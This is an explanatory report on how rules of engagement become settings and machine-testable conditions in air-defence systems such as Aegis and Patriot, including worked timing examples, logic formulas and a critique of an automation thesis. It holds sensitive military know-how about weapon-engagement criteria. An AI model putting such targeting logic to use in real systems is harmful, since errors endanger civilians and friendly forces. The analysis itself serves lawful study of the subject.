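# Translating Rules of Engagement into Weapon System Settings

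## Rules of engagement and the settings that carry them out

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority on when, where and how armed forces may use force. Governments and commanders write them in ordinary language, for people to read and apply. In air defence, computers do much of the work before a shot, and some systems can complete an engagement without human action. Two such systems are Aegis, the combat system (the linked sensors, computers, displays and weapons) of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system.

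A weapon system's behaviour depends on its program code and settings, not directly on the rules of engagement (ROE). Settings are stored values or conditions that change what the system does without changing the code. A setting may be a speed, a distance, a boundary on a map, a list of radio codes or a switch between automatic and manual operation. Somebody has to choose settings that keep the system's actions within the ROE.

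### What the rules contain

*Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of a handbook for US military lawyers, describes ROE as a commander's tool for regulating force and gives them policy, operational and legal purposes. The policy purpose may lead a government to forbid certain targets or weapons to avoid escalation or influence world opinion. The operational purpose is to set the limits within which a commander carries out the mission. For example, a unit abroad for a training exercise may have authority to fire only in self-defence. The legal purpose is to keep the commander's actions within domestic and international law. Lawyers do much of the drafting, but commanders are responsible for the ROE.

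The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* states that ROE can be stricter than the law but never looser. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) wrote this unclassified menu of model rules because nations often cannot show one another their real ones. The law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander may go further and prohibit every attack in which any civilian damage is foreseeable, but may not permit excessive harm. A subordinate who receives ROE may tighten them for his own forces but may not exceed them.

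Let L be the set of engagements that the law permits, R the set that the ROE permit, and S the set that a system will carry out by itself under its current settings. If the ROE are valid, R ⊆ L. Whoever writes the settings must ensure that S ⊆ R. If S reaches outside R, the system can fire where the rules forbid it. If S is much smaller than R, the system leaves authorised defence to human operators, who may be too slow. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, and this causes most of the practical difficulty.

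The main American text is the Standing Rules of Engagement, an instruction issued on 13 June 2005 by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. It was still current when the lawyers' handbook appeared in 2020. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom-of-information request. The first enclosure is unclassified and covers self-defence and the key definitions. Further enclosures, mostly secret, cover maritime, air, land, space and other operations. A catalogue of numbered "supplemental measures" then lists options that a commander can request or impose to fit the ROE to a mission. Measures 001 to 099 need the approval of the Secretary of Defense.

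The standing rules separate self-defence from mission accomplishment. A unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and supplemental measures cannot remove it. For mission accomplishment, the standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it or a higher authority has reserved it. Under the model rules by Cole and colleagues, by contrast, commanders must assume that they have no authority beyond self-defence for an action that no measure covers. Programmers face a similar choice, because software needs a default for any track (the running record of one detected object) that no stored condition covers.

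### Hostile act, hostile intent and identification

Under the US standing rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. Force that directly obstructs the mission of US forces also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against the same people and things. Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts the forces know at the time, and in the words of the Department of Defense text, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

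Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may engage its members without waiting for a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. *Rules of Engagement* describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement from conduct to status. To apply a rule based on status, the system has to establish what an object is and whom it belongs to. A rule based on conduct also requires somebody to judge what the object is about to do.

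No sensor measures intent. Cole and colleagues require both capability and intention for a finding of hostile intent, and they list indicators: aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, closing to weapon release range, illuminating a ship with radar, and ignoring queries and warnings. They add that no checklist is conclusive. The US standing rules include the same caveat and list considerations against firing on an aircraft. The crew may be lost, in distress, or defecting and in need of safe passage, or hijackers may have taken control. Civil aircraft may be nearby, and identification may be difficult both visually and electronically.

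Discussions of ROE often use the phrase "positive identification", but neither the unclassified definitions in the standing rules nor the Sanremo glossary includes it. In common US military usage it means reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. The ROE for each operation determine how much evidence is enough. The Sanremo compendium has a model rule for this, with a blank where the drafter specifies how many means of identification, and which combination, a unit must have before it attacks. The thirteen means listed include visual sighting, identification friend or foe (IFF, a radio query to which a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder replies with a code), data link information, flight path correlation, and the track's origin and behaviour. A completed rule might, to invent an example, require "any two of IFF, electronic intercept and track origin". Of all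 the model rules, this one comes closest to a setting, because a computer can count the means of identification obtained, although it cannot judge which combination is good enough.

Air-defence commanders also issue a much shorter order, the weapons control status. It sets how sure a unit must be before it fires. A commander can apply it to a whole area, to one part of the airspace or to one kind of target.

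| Status | Track identified as friendly | Unidentified track | Track identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Do not fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Do not fire | Do not fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Do not fire | Do not fire | Do not fire without a specific order |

The US Navy often says "weapons safe" for "weapons hold". All permissions in the table remain subject to the ROE in force, and the right of self-defence applies in every row. As the middle column shows, a change from tight to free exposes every unidentified aircraft in the area to fire, including an airliner with a faulty transponder. Under weapons tight, that airliner's protection depends on the criteria the system or its operators use to label a track hostile.

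### Why settings exist

Consider an anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and that a ship first detects at 25 kilometres. The time to impact is

25,000 m ÷ 300 m/s ≈ 83 seconds.

The detection range is realistic for a sea-skimming missile, because the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is close. A standard approximation for the radar horizon in kilometres is 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and target in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 3 metres, the horizon is about 25.5 kilometres.

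The crew cannot use all 83 seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second and that the captain wants the first interception at 10 kilometres, to leave room for another shot. The interceptor needs 11 seconds to get there, during which the missile covers 3.3 kilometres, so the ship must fire when the missile is 13.3 kilometres away, about 39 seconds after first detection. Cole and colleagues supply model wording for a radio query to an unidentified aircraft and for the warning that follows. Reading both aloud, with the positions, courses and speeds filled in, takes about 40 seconds. The US standing rules call for a warning only when time and circumstances permit, so they would not require one here. If eight such missiles arrived together and one officer took them in turn, the officer would have under five seconds for each.

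An airliner at cruising height clears the horizon much further out. If a radar picked it up at 200 kilometres, approaching at 250 metres a second, the crew would have over 13 minutes. That is enough time for people to apply a written rule, because they can call the aircraft, check a flight schedule and ask another ship.

Settings let commanders make part of the decision in advance, when they have hours to think, but they must make it without seeing the situation it will apply to. A condition that matches a sea-skimming missile may also match a friendly aircraft returning low and fast with its transponder off, and there may be no time to notice this during the engagement.

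### One track through an engagement

Military doctrine also separates choices made in advance from their execution. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) distinguishes force operations, which include planning and preparing, from engagement operations. The planning chapter of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) likewise covers ROE, identification, and the authorities to identify, commit and engage. The object in the following example is the missile from the calculation above, and all the setting values are invented. Most of the settings would already be in place when the object appeared.

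Detection is the first step. A radar receives echoes from waves, rain, birds and coastline as well as from aircraft, and filters discard most of them. A filter that removes everything slower than 40 metres a second lets the missile through but would also remove a small drone flying at 30. No later rule could apply to that drone, because its echoes would never reach the rest of the system.

The software then joins successive detections into a track. If a setting requires three detections and the radar scans that patch of sky every two seconds, the track appears at least four seconds after the first echo, when the missile is 1.2 kilometres closer. Requiring fewer detections saves time but produces more false tracks. Other settings govern how close two reports must be before the system treats them as one object. Ships and aircraft share tracks over Link 16, the standard US and allied radio data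 link, so the system can receive reports of the same aircraft from several sources. With a wide limit, the system can merge two aircraft into one track, and with a narrow one it can show a single aircraft as two.

A setting can decide the outcome at the identification step. If the system sends an IFF query and receives no reply, it compares the track with known flight paths and the reported positions of friendly units. Stored criteria then determine whether the combination of no reply, low altitude and high speed makes the track "unknown" or "hostile". A missing reply is weak evidence alone, because it could indicate a missile, a broken transponder or a friendly aircraft with the wrong code loaded. Under weapons tight, though, the label determines whether the unit may fire. In Patriot, either the software applies the label (automatic identification) or an operator does (manual identification).

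Evaluation ranks the track against others. The software computes a threat value, which measures how dangerous the track is to what the ship is defending. It calculates this value from quantities such as speed, heading and time to arrival. Settings fix the weight of each quantity and the threshold at which the system moves from watching the track to recommending fire. A track that ranks too low may wait while the crew deals with something else.

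Weapon assignment matches the track to an interceptor that can reach it. Stored settings narrow the options by limiting range, the number of interceptors per target and the areas where the ship may fire. These limits seldom determine whether the target is legitimate, but they can determine whether the ship engages it in time and where the debris falls.

Whether a person must act before the launch depends on the automation mode. In a semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement and waits for an operator's command. In an automatic mode, it fires on any track that meets the engagement criteria unless someone intervenes. The Aegis modes are variations on this choice. With the missile 39 seconds into its approach, a ten-second delay in the operator's command moves the first interception from 10 kilometres to about 7.8.

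Assessment is the last step in the sequence and may restart it. The first interceptor reaches the missile at 50 seconds, and the radar then checks for signs that the target has broken up or left its course. If the setting allows five seconds for this check and the interceptor missed, the missile travels another 1.5 kilometres towards the ship in that time. The second interceptor would then meet it a little over 6 kilometres from the ship. If the setting called for two interceptors at the outset, the ship would have a better chance of stopping the missile on the first attempt but fewer interceptors left for the next target.

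### Three layers of control

Different people make the choices in this example. The deepest layer is the program code, which the manufacturer writes and which stays fixed until a new software version arrives. It contains the methods for tracking and prediction, safety interlocks that no operator can switch off, and the list of attributes on which a condition can depend. If that list contains only speed, altitude, heading and IFF response, a commander cannot write a condition based on radio conversation with the pilot, however prominent it is in the ROE.

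The layer above the code is data loaded by a technical authority, typically a government programme office or engineering centre responsible for the system's configuration. The data includes the characteristics of known missiles, the radar signals the system uses to recognise emitters, weapon performance tables, and the default values and permitted ranges of other settings. Specialists can replace this data without rewriting the program. The crew normally has no authority to change it and may have no practical way to inspect it.

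Commanders and crews control the outermost layer. They enter the weapons control status, the automation mode, the current IFF codes, geographic zones and any criteria or thresholds the design lets them set, subject to approval by higher authority. They can make these changes in minutes, so they can follow a change in the ROE the same day.

The boundaries between layers differ from system to system, so a threshold written into the code in one design may be a field setting in another. A single rule can also need all three layers. For example, an order not to engage aircraft inside a civil air corridor unless they attack requires code that can compare a track's position with the corridor, correct coordinates loaded into the system, and a commander who has activated the restriction for the right altitudes. The rule fails if any layer fails, and a commander at the console may see only his own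 layer. When he orders weapons tight, he relies on criteria for classifying a track as hostile that other people may have chosen months before.

### What is public and what is secret

The rules themselves are partly secret. In the release, the Department of Defense kept the line "Aircrews may engage an airborne object" in the enclosure on air operations but withheld the conditions that follow. It also withheld the air-defence supplemental measures and the conditions under which an area air defence commander may direct an engagement. A sentence on when missile-capable aircraft may display hostile intent breaks off at the word "when". A measure's catalogue number and its meaning are each unclassified, but the two together are confidential.

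Settings are more revealing than rules. An enemy who knew the speed or altitude at which a ship labels a track hostile could fly just outside it, so governments keep current thresholds, identification criteria and threat libraries secret. Public doctrine and manuals describe the legal framework, the steps of an engagement, the kinds of setting that exist and who is responsible for them. Accident inquiries sometimes disclose how a particular crew had configured its system on a particular day. Academic work on threat evaluation shows how weights and thresholds behave mathematically, usually with invented values. None of these sources can establish which settings any ship or battery is using now.

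## Reducing a written rule to conditions a machine can test

A computer can apply a rule only after somebody has rewritten it as conditions that are true or false for a particular track. This takes knowledge of both the law and the machine. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), military lawyers must learn the capabilities and limits of weapon systems, operators must learn the legal limits on force, and both "must speak the same language". A lawyer working alone may write a condition that no sensor can check, and an engineer working alone may test for something the rule doesn't mention.

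Here is an invented rule for warships that escort merchant ships through a busy strait:

> Units may engage aircraft that attack the escorted ships or show hostile intent towards them. Units must not engage civil aircraft unless they attack. Engagement over neutral territory requires the force commander's approval.

### Splitting the rule

The first step is to separate permissions, prohibitions and exceptions. Cole and colleagues draft their model rules as prohibitions, restrictions and permissions, so a rule taken from their menu is already partly sorted. The escort rule contains a permission to engage aircraft that attack or show hostile intent, a prohibition on engaging civil aircraft, an exception for civil aircraft that attack, and a restriction requiring approval over neutral territory.

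For a given track, let A mean that it is attacking an escorted ship, H that it shows hostile intent towards one, C that it is civil, N that it is over neutral territory, and F that the force commander has approved. The rule becomes

may engage = (A or H) and (not C or A) and (not N or F).

This follows the text and is still wrong for a US ship. Suppose an aircraft over neutral territory fires at the warship itself. The escort rule covers only the merchant ships and the force commander has approved nothing, so the result is "no". Yet the standing rules, a separate document, oblige the captain to defend the ship. Let D mean that the unit may fire in its own defence. An engineer who adds D to the first bracket, beside A and H, still gets "no", because the third bracket fails as before. D has to stand outside all the brackets:

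may engage = D or [(A or H) and (not C or A) and (not N or F)].

Drafters easily lose exceptions like this because they are often in a different document from the rule they qualify. D also contains implicit conditions, such as necessity and proportionality, which need the same treatment.

Even the corrected formula determines only whether engagement is permitted. A captain who may engage may also hold fire, perhaps to save interceptors or because a warning could still work. Somebody must therefore also choose the automation mode, which determines what the machine does when engagement is permitted.

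### Finding a source for each term

The next two steps are to list every term in the rule and to identify which sensor or database could show whether each one applies. For the escort rule, the answers might look like this.

| Term | What could settle it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Radar measurements of speed, height and echo size | Some missiles and drones give similar measurements |
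| Escorted ship | A list of names with reported positions | A ship may join late or report a wrong position |
| Civil | A civil IFF code, a flight plan, a published air route | Transponders fail, flights run late, and an enemy can copy a code |
| Over neutral territory | Track position compared with a stored boundary | The track may lie within the radar's margin of error |
| Attack | Radar detection of a weapon leaving the aircraft | The radar may miss a small weapon |
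| Hostile intent | No sensor or database | Everything, until somebody chooses a substitute |
| Approval | An entry by an authorised person | The approval may not cover this track or this hour |

A machine cannot necessarily answer a yes-or-no question. Cole and colleagues include a targeting checklist of ten such questions. A computer could answer the second, whether the objective is on a no-strike list, by looking it up, and the sixth, whether the orders permit collateral damage, by reading a setting. No list contains the answer to the fourth, whether destroying the target would offer a definite military advantage, or the tenth, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with that advantage.

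Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose to handle the tenth question with numbers. If IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA the expected military advantage and p a threshold, an attack passes when

IH ÷ MA ≤ p.

A computer can easily compare harm with advantage, but it is difficult to assign numbers to them. Kwik and colleagues suggest that people score many possible outcomes and that engineers train a statistical model on the scores. They accept that human commanders do not think of either quantity as a number. In an invented example, a harm of 6 and an advantage of 10 give a ratio of 0.6, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so the attack fails the test. If the people who scored the examples had rated advantage a little higher and the model put it at 12, the ratio would be 0.5 and the attack would pass.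 Theirs is a position paper, and they do not claim that anyone can yet build the parts of such a system.

### Proxies for hostile intent

When a term cannot be tested directly, the fourth step is to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The indicators of hostile intent that Cole and colleagues list are a natural starting point. "Closing within weapon release range" is easy to convert because it needs only a distance and a stored weapon range for the type of aircraft. "Adopting an attack profile" takes more work because somebody has to specify which combinations of height, speed and heading count as one.

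One possible ingredient is how close the aircraft would come if it kept its present course. If R is its distance and θ the angle between its course and the direct line to the ship, it will pass at a distance of

d = R × sin θ.

At 50 kilometres and an angle of 3 degrees, the closest approach d is 2.6 kilometres. A hypothetical condition of "closest approach under 4 kilometres" would mark this aircraft as threatening. If the radar's heading measurement were off by 2 degrees and gave an angle of 5 degrees, d would be 4.4 kilometres and the aircraft would not meet the condition. An airliner whose route happened to pass over the ship would also meet the condition.

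Harmless aircraft usually far outnumber attackers, so even a good proxy can flag mostly harmless aircraft. Suppose 1,000 aircraft pass the ship in a month, 2 of them are attackers, and the chosen proxies flag 95 percent of attackers and 2 percent of everything else. These figures are invented, and generous. The system would flag about 2 attackers and 20 harmless aircraft. Requiring a further indicator would reduce the number of harmless aircraft flagged, but it would also give an attacker one more way to avoid being flagged. Some designs add indicators into a threat value instead of using a strict yes or no.

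A crew can also strengthen a proxy by provoking a response. Cole and colleagues recommend, among other measures, changing the ship's course and speed to see whether the aircraft keeps its attack profile. An airliner on a fixed route will not turn to follow. But this test takes time, and an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in a minute.

Three incidents in the late 1980s led to disputes in the United States over ROE, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. Commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules that clarified their authority to act against hostile intent but gave crews no better means of detecting it. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Six months later F-14 fighters from the carrier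 *John F. Kennedy* engaged two Libyan MiG-23s.

### Missing data and the named person

The fifth step is to decide what happens when a value is missing. Three-valued logic (true, false and unknown) handles this. A statement joined by "and" is false if any part is false, true if every part is true, and otherwise unknown. A statement joined by "or" is true if any part is true, false if every part is false, and otherwise unknown.

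A track over open sea might meet the proxies for hostile intent towards an escorted ship but have attacked nobody. If it gives no IFF reply and matches no flight plan, nobody knows whether it is civil. In the escort formula, the first and third brackets are then true and the second is unknown, so the result is unknown. This result is correct, and it shows the designer that another decision is needed.

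Now suppose the programmer stores every missing value as false. "Civil" becomes false and "not civil" becomes true, so the system treats an unidentified aircraft as military and the formula permits fire. If the missing value were hostile intent, the same convention would block fire. Whoever writes the conditions therefore has to check whether a missing value in each term makes firing easier or harder, starting with the terms that contain "not". When a value is missing, the system can hold fire, test again after the next radar scan, use the last known value for a limited time, assume the worse case, or ask a person.

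An "else" at the end of a condition can cause a similar error. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who can choose between several targets offering a similar military advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. In Kwik and colleagues' formula for this rule, if options x and y offer similar advantage and x causes less harm, the system selects x, and otherwise it selects y. If x has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1, and y has an advantage of 2 and a harm of 5, the advantages are not similar, so the system selects y, which is worse on both counts. If the labels are swapped, it selects the other option. The treaty rule does not cover targets whose advantages are not similar, so the formula should return no answer for them and leave the choice to the other tests.

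The sixth step is to refer whatever the machine cannot settle to a named person. Under the model rules, a drafter can state that a specified level of command retains a rule, so that nobody may use it without that commander's approval. The approval may cover one case, a period, an area or a whole mission. For F in the escort formula, the system must therefore store who approved, for what area and until when, not just a yes. The designer must also decide what happens if the commander does not answer. In the earlier example of a sea-skimming missile, the ship had 39 seconds between detection and launch, so asking a distant headquarters would in practice have meant holding fire.

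### Sanders's ROE unit

*Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009) takes several of these steps for one kind of weapon. Joshua Sanders, a US Navy lieutenant commander, wrote it as a master's thesis in computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School. He argues for automation because ballistic missile defence leaves people too little time to play any useful part in the decision except to override it. Sanders designed the unit but did not build it, and nobody fielded it. He left testing, refining the rules and resolving conflicts between them to future work.

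The unit is part of a "battle manager", the computer that accepts targets and engagement orders from the command system and sends instructions to the launcher. The unit consists of an expert system, which stores if-then rules and works out which of them apply, and a database of "domain knowledge", which records sensors, missiles, launch platforms and commands, and how they relate to one another. When a sensor report arrives, the unit compares it with the rules and the database and outputs "shoot", "don't shoot" or "wait". Operators can add or change rules without reprogramming the unit, so the rules are settings in the sense used here.

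Sanders derived the rules, which he calls policies, from four scenarios: an attack with several warheads by a known adversary during a period of tension, the same attack without warning, a missile of unidentified type, and a launch that turns out to be harmless. For each he asked what a commander would worry about. In the last scenario, for example, the sensors and the intelligence reports disagree, so a commander would want to consider where the data came from. The numbers in the rules are his illustrations and do not come from a real system.

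| Policy | "Shoot if ..." |
|---|---|
| 1 | Three sources supply data for the intercept |
| 1b | Two sources supply data, and an authorised operator overrides the shortfall |
| 2 | The system has coordinates, time, speed and weapon type for a moving threat |
| 3 | The engagement falls within a preset window, with stored latitudes and longitudes |
| 4 | The engagement window lies a set distance, for example 300 miles, outside foreign airspace or territory other than the enemy's |
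| 5 | The location or tracking data have passed validation |
| 6 | The last database update is no more than 10 days old |
| 7 | The calculated chance of success is at least 80 percent |
| 8 | The weapon's speed and flight pattern match what the database holds for its type |
| 9 | The system can identify the threat, or has reclassified a harmless event as a threat |
| 10 | No higher authority overrides the system |

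Several of these policies are harder to test than they look. Policy 1 does not define "source". If one ship's radar makes a track and two other ships relay it over Link 16, a program could count one radar as three sources. The "300 miles" in policy 4 could mean statute miles (483 kilometres) or nautical miles (556 kilometres), so an engagement 500 kilometres out passes on one reading and fails on the other. The 80 percent in policy 7 could apply to a single interceptor or to a salvo. Two interceptors that each have a 60 percent chance of success, and that fail independently, have a combined chance of 1 − 0.4² = 84 percent. Policy 7 also does not cover the last opportunity to intercept, when waiting for 80 percent means letting the warhead land.

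### "Shoot if" and "shoot only if"

Every policy begins "Shoot if", which in ordinary logic makes the condition that follows sufficient, so the system fires whenever that condition is true. "Shoot only if" makes the condition necessary, so the system does not fire without it. When a policy lists several necessary conditions, they are read as joined by "and", and all of them must be true before the system can fire. Sufficient conditions are read as joined by "or", so any one of them is enough to make it fire.

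Whether the system fires on a track can depend on whether it must satisfy every policy or only one. Suppose a track has data from two sources, no operator override, an engagement point 250 miles from foreign airspace and an 85 percent chance of success, and that it meets all the other policies. If the system must satisfy every policy, it holds fire because the track fails policies 1 and 1b on sources and policy 4 on distance. If any one policy is enough, it fires because the 85 percent chance of success satisfies policy 7.

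The second reading becomes absurd when the other policies are taken singly. A database refreshed yesterday would be reason enough to fire at anything, and so would the absence of an order to stop. Sanders evidently meant the first reading. He describes the policies as constraints, and in his worked example of an engagement he writes that policy 1 "needs to be met". The intended rule is therefore

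shoot only if (1 or 1b) and 2 and 3 and 4 and 5 and 6 and 7 and 8 and 9 and 10.

A programmer given only the list would have to guess this, along with the single "or" near the beginning. Kwik and colleagues, by contrast, state in their framework that a decision must pass every test.

Sanders then translates the first three policies into a table of conditions and actions, which is closer to code but still ambiguous. Three sources lead to "shoot", two sources without an override lead to "don't shoot", and complete tracking data (coordinates, time, speed and weapon type) leads to "shoot". A track with complete tracking data from two sources and no override therefore meets the conditions for both actions. The architecture he adapted includes a component to detect such conflicts, but he leaves open whether the system or a human maintainer should resolve them, and whether the technology to do it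 automatically exists. No policy leads to "wait", which is one of the unit's three possible answers.

Joining all the conditions with "and" also makes the system more likely to hold fire on a real missile. Suppose each of ten conditions correctly passes a real missile 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all ten pass is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, so the system would hold fire on nearly one real missile in five. The 98 percent is invented, and the independence is doubtful, because policies 2, 5, 7 and 8 all use the same track and would tend to fail together. Whatever the true figures, each condition a cautious drafter adds can reduce the number of missiles the system engages but cannot increase it.

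### The eleven-day-old database

Policy 6 is one extra condition that can defeat the system's purpose. A real missile might be heading for a city, tracked by three sources, with valid data, an engagement point 400 miles from foreign airspace and a 90 percent chance of success. If the last database update was 11 days ago and the policies are joined by "and", the system would hold fire because Policy 6 is not met. A "wait" response would not help, because the database would keep getting older as the missile approached.

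An operator can excuse a missing source under policy 1b, but no policy lets anyone excuse an old database. A higher authority can use policy 10 to stop a shot but not to release one. Sanders adds that the age limit may have to drop from 10 days to 1 or 2 where operations are intense. The stricter limit would apply where crews are busiest and most likely to miss an update.

Sanders's condition is reasonable because the database holds the enemy's order of battle and the inventory of weapons, and both change. But his list gives the database's age, a maintenance matter, the same veto as a limit on where force is lawful. An old inventory does not make a radar measurement of a missile's position doubtful, so only the conditions that depend on the database should be affected. On day 11, policy 8 could become "unknown" and go to an officer, while the tracking conditions stayed the same. Better still,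 the system could warn the crew on day 8, when there is time to load an update.

The age of a database entry is also only a proxy for its accuracy. In Sanders's worked example, the database lists a submarine that carries one class of missile, but records only a different class as having the range to act against the threatening country. Sanders concludes that either the system finds no suitable weapon or somebody amends the entry. An update the previous day would have satisfied policy 6 without necessarily correcting the entry.

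### Schieman's three obstacles

Better drafting would fix most of the faults Sanders lists, but Kevin Schieman of the United States Military Academy doubts that drafting can go far enough. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) responds to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had argued for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) because they might obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman replies that following law is harder than it looks, because people do much of it without noticing. He names three obstacles, each of which affects defence against missiles and defence against crewed aircraft differently.

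Rules differ in kind. Some are commands that join a definite condition to a definite action, as computer instructions do. Others grant a permission, as the rules of chess permit a player to castle, or state a principle so general that it governs countless cases. Law mixes all three. Sanders's "Shoot if" turns conditions on a permission into commands, which is the mistake Schieman has in mind. The rules for firing on a missile already flying at the ship involve little of this mixing, because a missile has no crew to warn or spare. The main remaining limits concern friendly forces and where debris may fall. With a crewed aircraft, the permission to fire comes with a duty to warn if time allows and a list of innocent explanations that the ship's crew must weigh.

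The second obstacle is that the words in a rule can change meaning. Schieman's example is an article of Additional Protocol I on operations at sea and in the air, which requires "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses. The rule is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high and permissive if it is low. Adding exceptions may not help. When he tries to tell his child exactly when hitting is allowed, he arrives at "unless it is strictly necessary", which is as vague as what he started with. In air defence the corresponding words are "imminent" and "hostile intent". There is little room for dispute about how either applies to a sea-skimming missile 83 seconds from impact, but much more when an aircraft has turned towards the ship at 60 kilometres. Allies may also use the words for different purposes. Cole and colleagues note that some nations connect hostile act and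 hostile intent with accomplishing the mission, not with self-defence. A coalition could therefore load identical conditions into its ships and still disagree about what the conditions permit.

The third obstacle, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that nobody applies a rule in isolation. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing an enemy "treacherously", and lawyers read this as a ban on assassination, which a reader could not work out from the sentence itself. He also describes counter-insurgency rules that let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even when these seemed to be collecting the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. To judge that rule, a soldier has to know what protection the Geneva Conventions give to medical transport, the purpose of that protection and the enemy's habits. In missile defence, the crew needs little of this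 wider knowledge once it knows that the track is a missile. For an unidentified aircraft, almost anything may matter, including a delayed airline flight, a radio call that another ship heard or a diplomatic crisis that began that morning.

### How much a narrow task removes

Schieman considers the objection to his argument that commanders need machines whose behaviour complies with the law, whether or not the machines follow rules in any deeper sense. He has some sympathy for this objection, but he worries about machines that learn lawful behaviour from examples. Such a machine would learn something close to "never target civilians", but no one could confirm that it had learned exactly that, and it might fail in situations unlike its training. He therefore suspects that data-driven methods may prove inadequate "for all but the narrowest of tasks".

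Missile defence by explicit conditions avoids much of this, because an engineer can read the written conditions and the task is about as narrow as any in war. ROE are also more specific than the law in Schieman's examples. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) published a post proposing ROE as a framework for regulating military AI because they are specific and concrete but still flexible. Santos, de la Fuente Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Representing multi-national rules of engagement using ontologies and rules as constraints*, applied formal rules to choosing between courses of action, where planners have more time to correct a mistake than a crew under attack.

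Kwik and colleagues offer a compromise in which learned components supply the inputs and the final tests are explicit rules that people can inspect. Some run-time rule checkers for AI agents have a broadly similar design. They think software may soon be able to distinguish military from civil aircraft, but that distinguishing combatants from civilians is much harder. If the learned component classifies a civil aircraft as military, however, the explicit rules will work as written but on a false input.

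The argument that the automatic rule is safe because it is narrow has a similar limit. Simple conditions are safe for missiles because few of Schieman's questions remain open once a missile is in flight. But the system must first identify the track as a missile, which it infers from speed, height and heading. If an aircraft matches the missile profile, the system applies the simple rule to it when the complicated one was needed. People can reduce this risk beforehand by limiting the automatic rule to certain hours, areas or directions of approach, but the crew must then handle any missiles outside those limits.

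## Writing Aegis doctrine statements

An Aegis crew automates part of the ship's defence by entering if-then rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. The statements go into Command and Decision, the computer element that directs the radar and the weapons. The Navy first fielded Aegis in 1983, and more than eighty US warships carried it by the time Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, wrote about its automation in *Army of None* (2018). Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, where he interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, and watched simulated engagements. His account is detailed, but it relies heavily on one officer's explanations and on a demonstration that the Navy ran for him.

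Aegis crews help write the rules, which distinguishes Aegis from Patriot as the Army used it in 2003. Patriot operators had a handful of modes, and other people had written the rules within those modes years earlier.

### The parts of a statement

*Trust in the Machine* (2019), which Navy commander Christi Montgomery wrote at the Naval War College, lists what a doctrine statement can test. Montgomery took the list from a 1987 article by John Gersh in the *Naval Engineers Journal*. The example conditions below are invented.

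| Attribute | What it covers | Example condition |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Air, surface or subsurface | Air |
| Geometry | Range, bearing, altitude, map coordinates | Within 25 kilometres |
| Kinematics | Course, speed, inbound or outbound, closest point of approach | Inbound, faster than 200 metres a second |
| IFF response | The reply, if any, to the radio query | No valid reply |
| Identity | The label on the track | Not friendly |

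A statement uses these attributes to define the tracks it covers, the area where it applies and the conditions a track must meet. It then specifies a response, such as preparing an engagement or firing.

The list puts airliners, fighters and anti-ship missiles in the same category, "air". This matters for ROE because a crew can't exclude aircraft from a statement by category alone. They have to use height and speed as proxies, or rely on an identity label that a person or system has already applied.

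Radar emissions are also missing from the list. In *The Detect-to-Engage Sequence*, a Navy training text, the reader plays the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre of a cruiser facing a fictional Nation Q. When an attack aircraft nears missile range and its radar switches from searching to tracking a single target, the officer concludes under the ROE that the aircraft has shown hostile intent. A doctrine statement using only the 1987 attributes could not test for that switch, but the officer could relabel the track as hostile, and a statement could act on the label. Later software may test more attributes.

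The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the arrangement in more general terms. Manual writers must explain a "doctrine management function", through which people insert doctrine to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions to threats and the tactical environment. They must also cover the factors in threat evaluation, including a track's position relative to the defended zone, identification, course, speed and altitude. These factors overlap heavily with the attributes in Gersh's list.

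On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" can also mean the publications that explain how to fight the ship, as in *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, a Navy command course slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The captain's own instructions are separate. *Battle Orders*, from the same course, advises captains to use them to define the tactical action officer's latitude to release weapons, and recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses. FAS's *Fighting Notebook* adds an ROE summary sheet and threat timelines to the recommended contents. An officer can compare a doctrine statement with the summary sheet, but the computer acts only on the statement.

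### Kinds of statement

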